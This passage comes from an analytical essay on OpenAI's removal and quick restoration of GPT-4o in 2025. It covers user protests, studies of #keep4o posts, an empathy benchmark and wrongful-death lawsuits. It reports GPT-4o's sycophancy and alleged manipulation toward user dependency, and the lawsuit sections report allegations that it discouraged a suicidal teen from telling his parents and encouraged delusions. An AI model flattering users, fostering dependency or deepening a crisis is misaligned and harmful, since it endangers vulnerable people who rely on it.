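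On 14 August, Altman, Turley and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model and had not considered that some users had formed parasocial, or one-sided, relationships with GPT-4o. Altman said these users were "a very small percentage." When a reporter asked whether he had felt any grief for GPT-4o himself, he replied, "I had not an ounce of that."

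OpenAI reversed a major decision within a day, and the ease of doing so probably explains the speed at least as well as the size of the protest does. GPT-4o was still running in the API and in voice mode, and OpenAI had already built a legacy-models setting for business customers. Demand for the model also went beyond the small group Altman counted as intensely attached to it. Many others wanted it for work or liked it better.

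### Was OpenAI afraid of losing subscribers?

Some subscribers threatened to leave. According to thezvi, one who posts as Levelsio wrote that GPT-5 might make him switch to the app of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and another expected to unsubscribe until the model improved. But OpenAI published no cancellation figures, and angry threats don't reliably predict whether people will cancel.

Altman said at the dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. That is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT subscribers were leaving, because API customers are developers, who had just gained GPT-5 without losing GPT-4o.

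Wu cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. Revenue for that month reached $20.3 million, then a record. Launching a new model can evidently increase subscriptions, but we can't infer from these figures how many people would have canceled over losing GPT-4o 15 months later.

The commercial motive is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, as a company worried about cancellations would. But a company short of computing power might do the same. According to Roytburg, Altman told the reporters that OpenAI had better models it could not offer because it lacked the capacity.

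### What the critics wanted

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, argued that AI companies should not shut off a model without warning unless the model risks catastrophic harm. He thought people deserved at least several months to switch models. He also wanted companies to let users control which model they use, or at least show them which one is answering.

Newton, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared OpenAI's launch with Anthropic's retirement of three Claude 3 models. Anthropic announced the retirement in May 2025 and shut off access two months later, which gave users time to prepare. About 200 people still held a mock funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse.

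Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-4o "pretty toxic" and wrote on thezvi that in theory he wished OpenAI had "stood their ground", though he agreed that it had little choice given the reaction. He blamed OpenAI for failing to foresee that reaction and for removing the old model before people had a chance to try GPT-5. He and Newton disagreed about whether GPT-4o was worth keeping, but both thought OpenAI had been wrong to remove it overnight.

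Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that the outcry might be a good sign. He wrote that he would expect it if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy and manipulation, and that if that was what had happened, OpenAI had made the right choice. But people would also have protested if GPT-5 were merely curt or worse at fiction, or if they had lost a useful tool without warning, so the outcry is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

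His warning to other companies does not depend on that inference. He pointed out that users who boundlessly love a model love something the company plans to "kill 6 months later". He thought this could lead to news stories about psychosis, and perhaps eventually to a user attacking a company's offices.

Many users rejected the idea that they missed being flattered. One wrote on r/ChatGPT that GPT-4o was better at creative work, and agreed that deep emotional bonds with AI were harmful in the long run. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because he found plenty of comments such as "I lost my only friend overnight" in the same discussions. Both may have been right about different people. Another user said GPT-4o had calmed them during rocket attacks, which is comfort but not necessarily flattery.

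### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) counts the reasons protesters gave in 1,482 English-language posts that used #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and labeled every post. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a friend, and about 13% expressed instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model for work or other tasks. Each figure includes the 6.3% of posts that expressed both.

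Attachment was therefore about twice as common as practical reliance. But about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither, and 59% did not fit any of the study's ten categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few very active campaigners could have shifted the percentages.

Lai also tested whether people who complained of losing their choice of model were more likely to write about their rights. Using lists of phrases to classify posts, Lai found rights language in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others, but no clear link between a loss of choice and the language of grief.

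Lai calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" that turned individual grievances into collective protest. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the test shows only that certain words tended to appear together. The result also rests on very few posts. Rights language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". It appeared in 6 of the 41 posts (14.6%) that mentioned the loss of choice explicitly but more mildly, a rate no higher than in the remaining posts.

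Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. It could assign up to two reasons to each post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
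| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 11.4% |

No single reason for protesting dominated, which counts against the view that the protesters were all lonely people missing a companion. Their demands also varied. In 46% of the posts that made an explicit demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or otherwise be accountable. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only about 1% they asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

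The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, comparing one human coder's labels with the majority label from five AI models. Agreement ranged from moderate to good. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands this way.

Neither study can settle whether people missed GPT-4o's flattery. Few people would give "it flattered me" as their reason, and someone who enjoyed constant agreement might sincerely describe it as warmth or understanding. Wu acknowledges that the reasons people give in public may not include all their motives.

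*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X. Naito found emotional attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of 76 English ones (38%). Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The study did not test that explanation, and the gap could also reflect which users in each country post on X.

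Naito's coding was also less consistent than the paper reports. Naito and an AI model labeled the posts separately, and the paper gives their agreement as 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance. But they disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, which is 82% agreement before any correction, so the corrected figure must be lower, probably around 0.7. Naito also put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which would tend to raise the attachment figures. The difference between the languages is large enough that it would probably remain despite these problems, but the individual percentages are less reliable.

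The most vivid accounts of grief come from people who regard an AI as a partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for AI companionship, found members mourning changes to their companions. One said that what they wanted made moving their companion to GPT-5 almost impossible. Altman had mentioned the same community at the dinner as an example of a rare kind of relationship. The study shows how strong these attachments can be, but it can't show whether he was right that they are rare, since people join such a forum because they have an AI companion.

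### Why a hashtag cannot measure opinion

Like the AMA thread, #keep4o mostly attracted people who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The finding that 27% of tagged posts express attachment can therefore help explain why those people objected, but not how many users who didn't post agreed with them.

Collecting more posts does not solve this. Wu's 6,270 accounts are fewer than one for every 100,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. This does not prove that support for GPT-4o was tiny, because most people who like a product never post about it, and nobody knows how many silent supporters there were for each post.

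Researchers would need a random sample of ChatGPT users, including people who never post, to measure how common the view was. OpenAI did not publish separate usage figures for subscribers. Those figures would include people who never post, though they would measure use rather than attachment.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

A common complaint was that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small member of the GPT-5 family. The 14 scenarios included grief, panic attacks and a lonely person growing dependent on the AI. Each model went through each scenario five times, producing 2,100 responses in total, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 10.

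| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores were too close to tell apart statistically. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing that someone was in danger, while GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice. The result Keeman and Keeman consider most critical for safety came from a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Across only five runs per model, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

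The study does not show that users imagined the change. It instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference people complained about. It also tested the models through the API, and its GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini may not have been the versions protesters had used in ChatGPT. Average empathy scores were near 9, which left little room for one model to score much higher than the others. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, and the study did not compare its scores with those of human experts.

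People may also have missed something the test did not measure, such as humor, enthusiasm or longer replies. The results on crises are more useful for judging the reversal, because they suggest that GPT-4o may have been worse at noticing danger, a weakness OpenAI had described just before it launched GPT-5.

### The lawsuits

Several families say GPT-4o contributed to a relative's death. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first lawsuit over such a death on 26 August 2025, 18 days after the AMA, so it cannot have influenced the decision to restore the model. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven legal claims, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company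 put engagement ahead of safety.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It blames misuse of ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts. He says the company rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

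Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Another came in December over a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that Soelberg was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026) reports another suit, from June 2026, alleging that GPT-4o played a part in a 24-year-old woman's suicide.

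OpenAI lost a ruling in the Soelberg litigation in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). It had objected to facing a federal suit over Soelberg's death alongside a state suit over his mother's. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue because their allegations differed enough. He did not decide whether the model had encouraged delusions or caused either death.

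The California state courts have grouped many of the private cases into one proceeding in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says one of its cases joined that proceeding on 3 February 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued separately on 14 October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. The states' suits concern OpenAI's products generally, not just GPT-4o.

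On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The number of suits shows that the allegations are serious and widespread, but not that they are true.

### Can attachment stop a company from withdrawing a model?

If GPT-4o was dangerous, the reversal set a worrying precedent. Naito argues that people who have used a model for long enough may experience its replacement as losing a companion. Their protests make the model harder to change or remove, so the company may keep it for longer than it should, even with known safety problems. On this view, a company has only a limited time to correct a model before users' attachment makes that difficult.

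OpenAI's conduct fits part of this argument. In April 2025 it withdrew a sycophantic update after four days, but when it removed GPT-4o in August, it reversed the decision in under two days. People had had more than a year to grow attached to GPT-4o and little time to get used to the update.

Some OpenAI staff found the attachment unsettling. An employee who posts as roon received messages asking for GPT-4o's return and thought many were "clearly written by 4o", according to thezvi. Most likely, people had asked the chatbot to help write them, as they did with other writing. According to Wu, roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a since-deleted November post, meaning that its behavior did not match what its makers should want, and hoped it would die soon.

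But protests by users attached to GPT-4o delayed its removal by only six months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when posting under #keep4o was at its highest level in Wu's data, and did not reverse the decision this time. By then most subscribers had moved to newer models, so the removal affected fewer people.

OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for either removal, so neither shows what would happen if it had to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous. OpenAI would find it harder to give in to protests after publicly calling a model unsafe. Naito's study documents attachment in 150 posts but does not measure how much protest a company can withstand.

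OpenAI was right to bring GPT-4o back, mainly because it had removed the model without notice. People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support were among those most likely to suffer from losing it overnight, even if they would eventually have been better off with a different model. Newton makes a strong case for several months of notice, and Mowshowitz's low opinion of GPT-4o does not undermine it.

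OpenAI handled the return less well. It could have announced an end date in August, which would have given people time to adjust without suggesting that enough usage might save the model. OpenAI also knew before the launch that the model was weak at spotting distress, yet Turley didn't confirm that the company was testing its safety routing until about seven weeks after GPT-4o's return.
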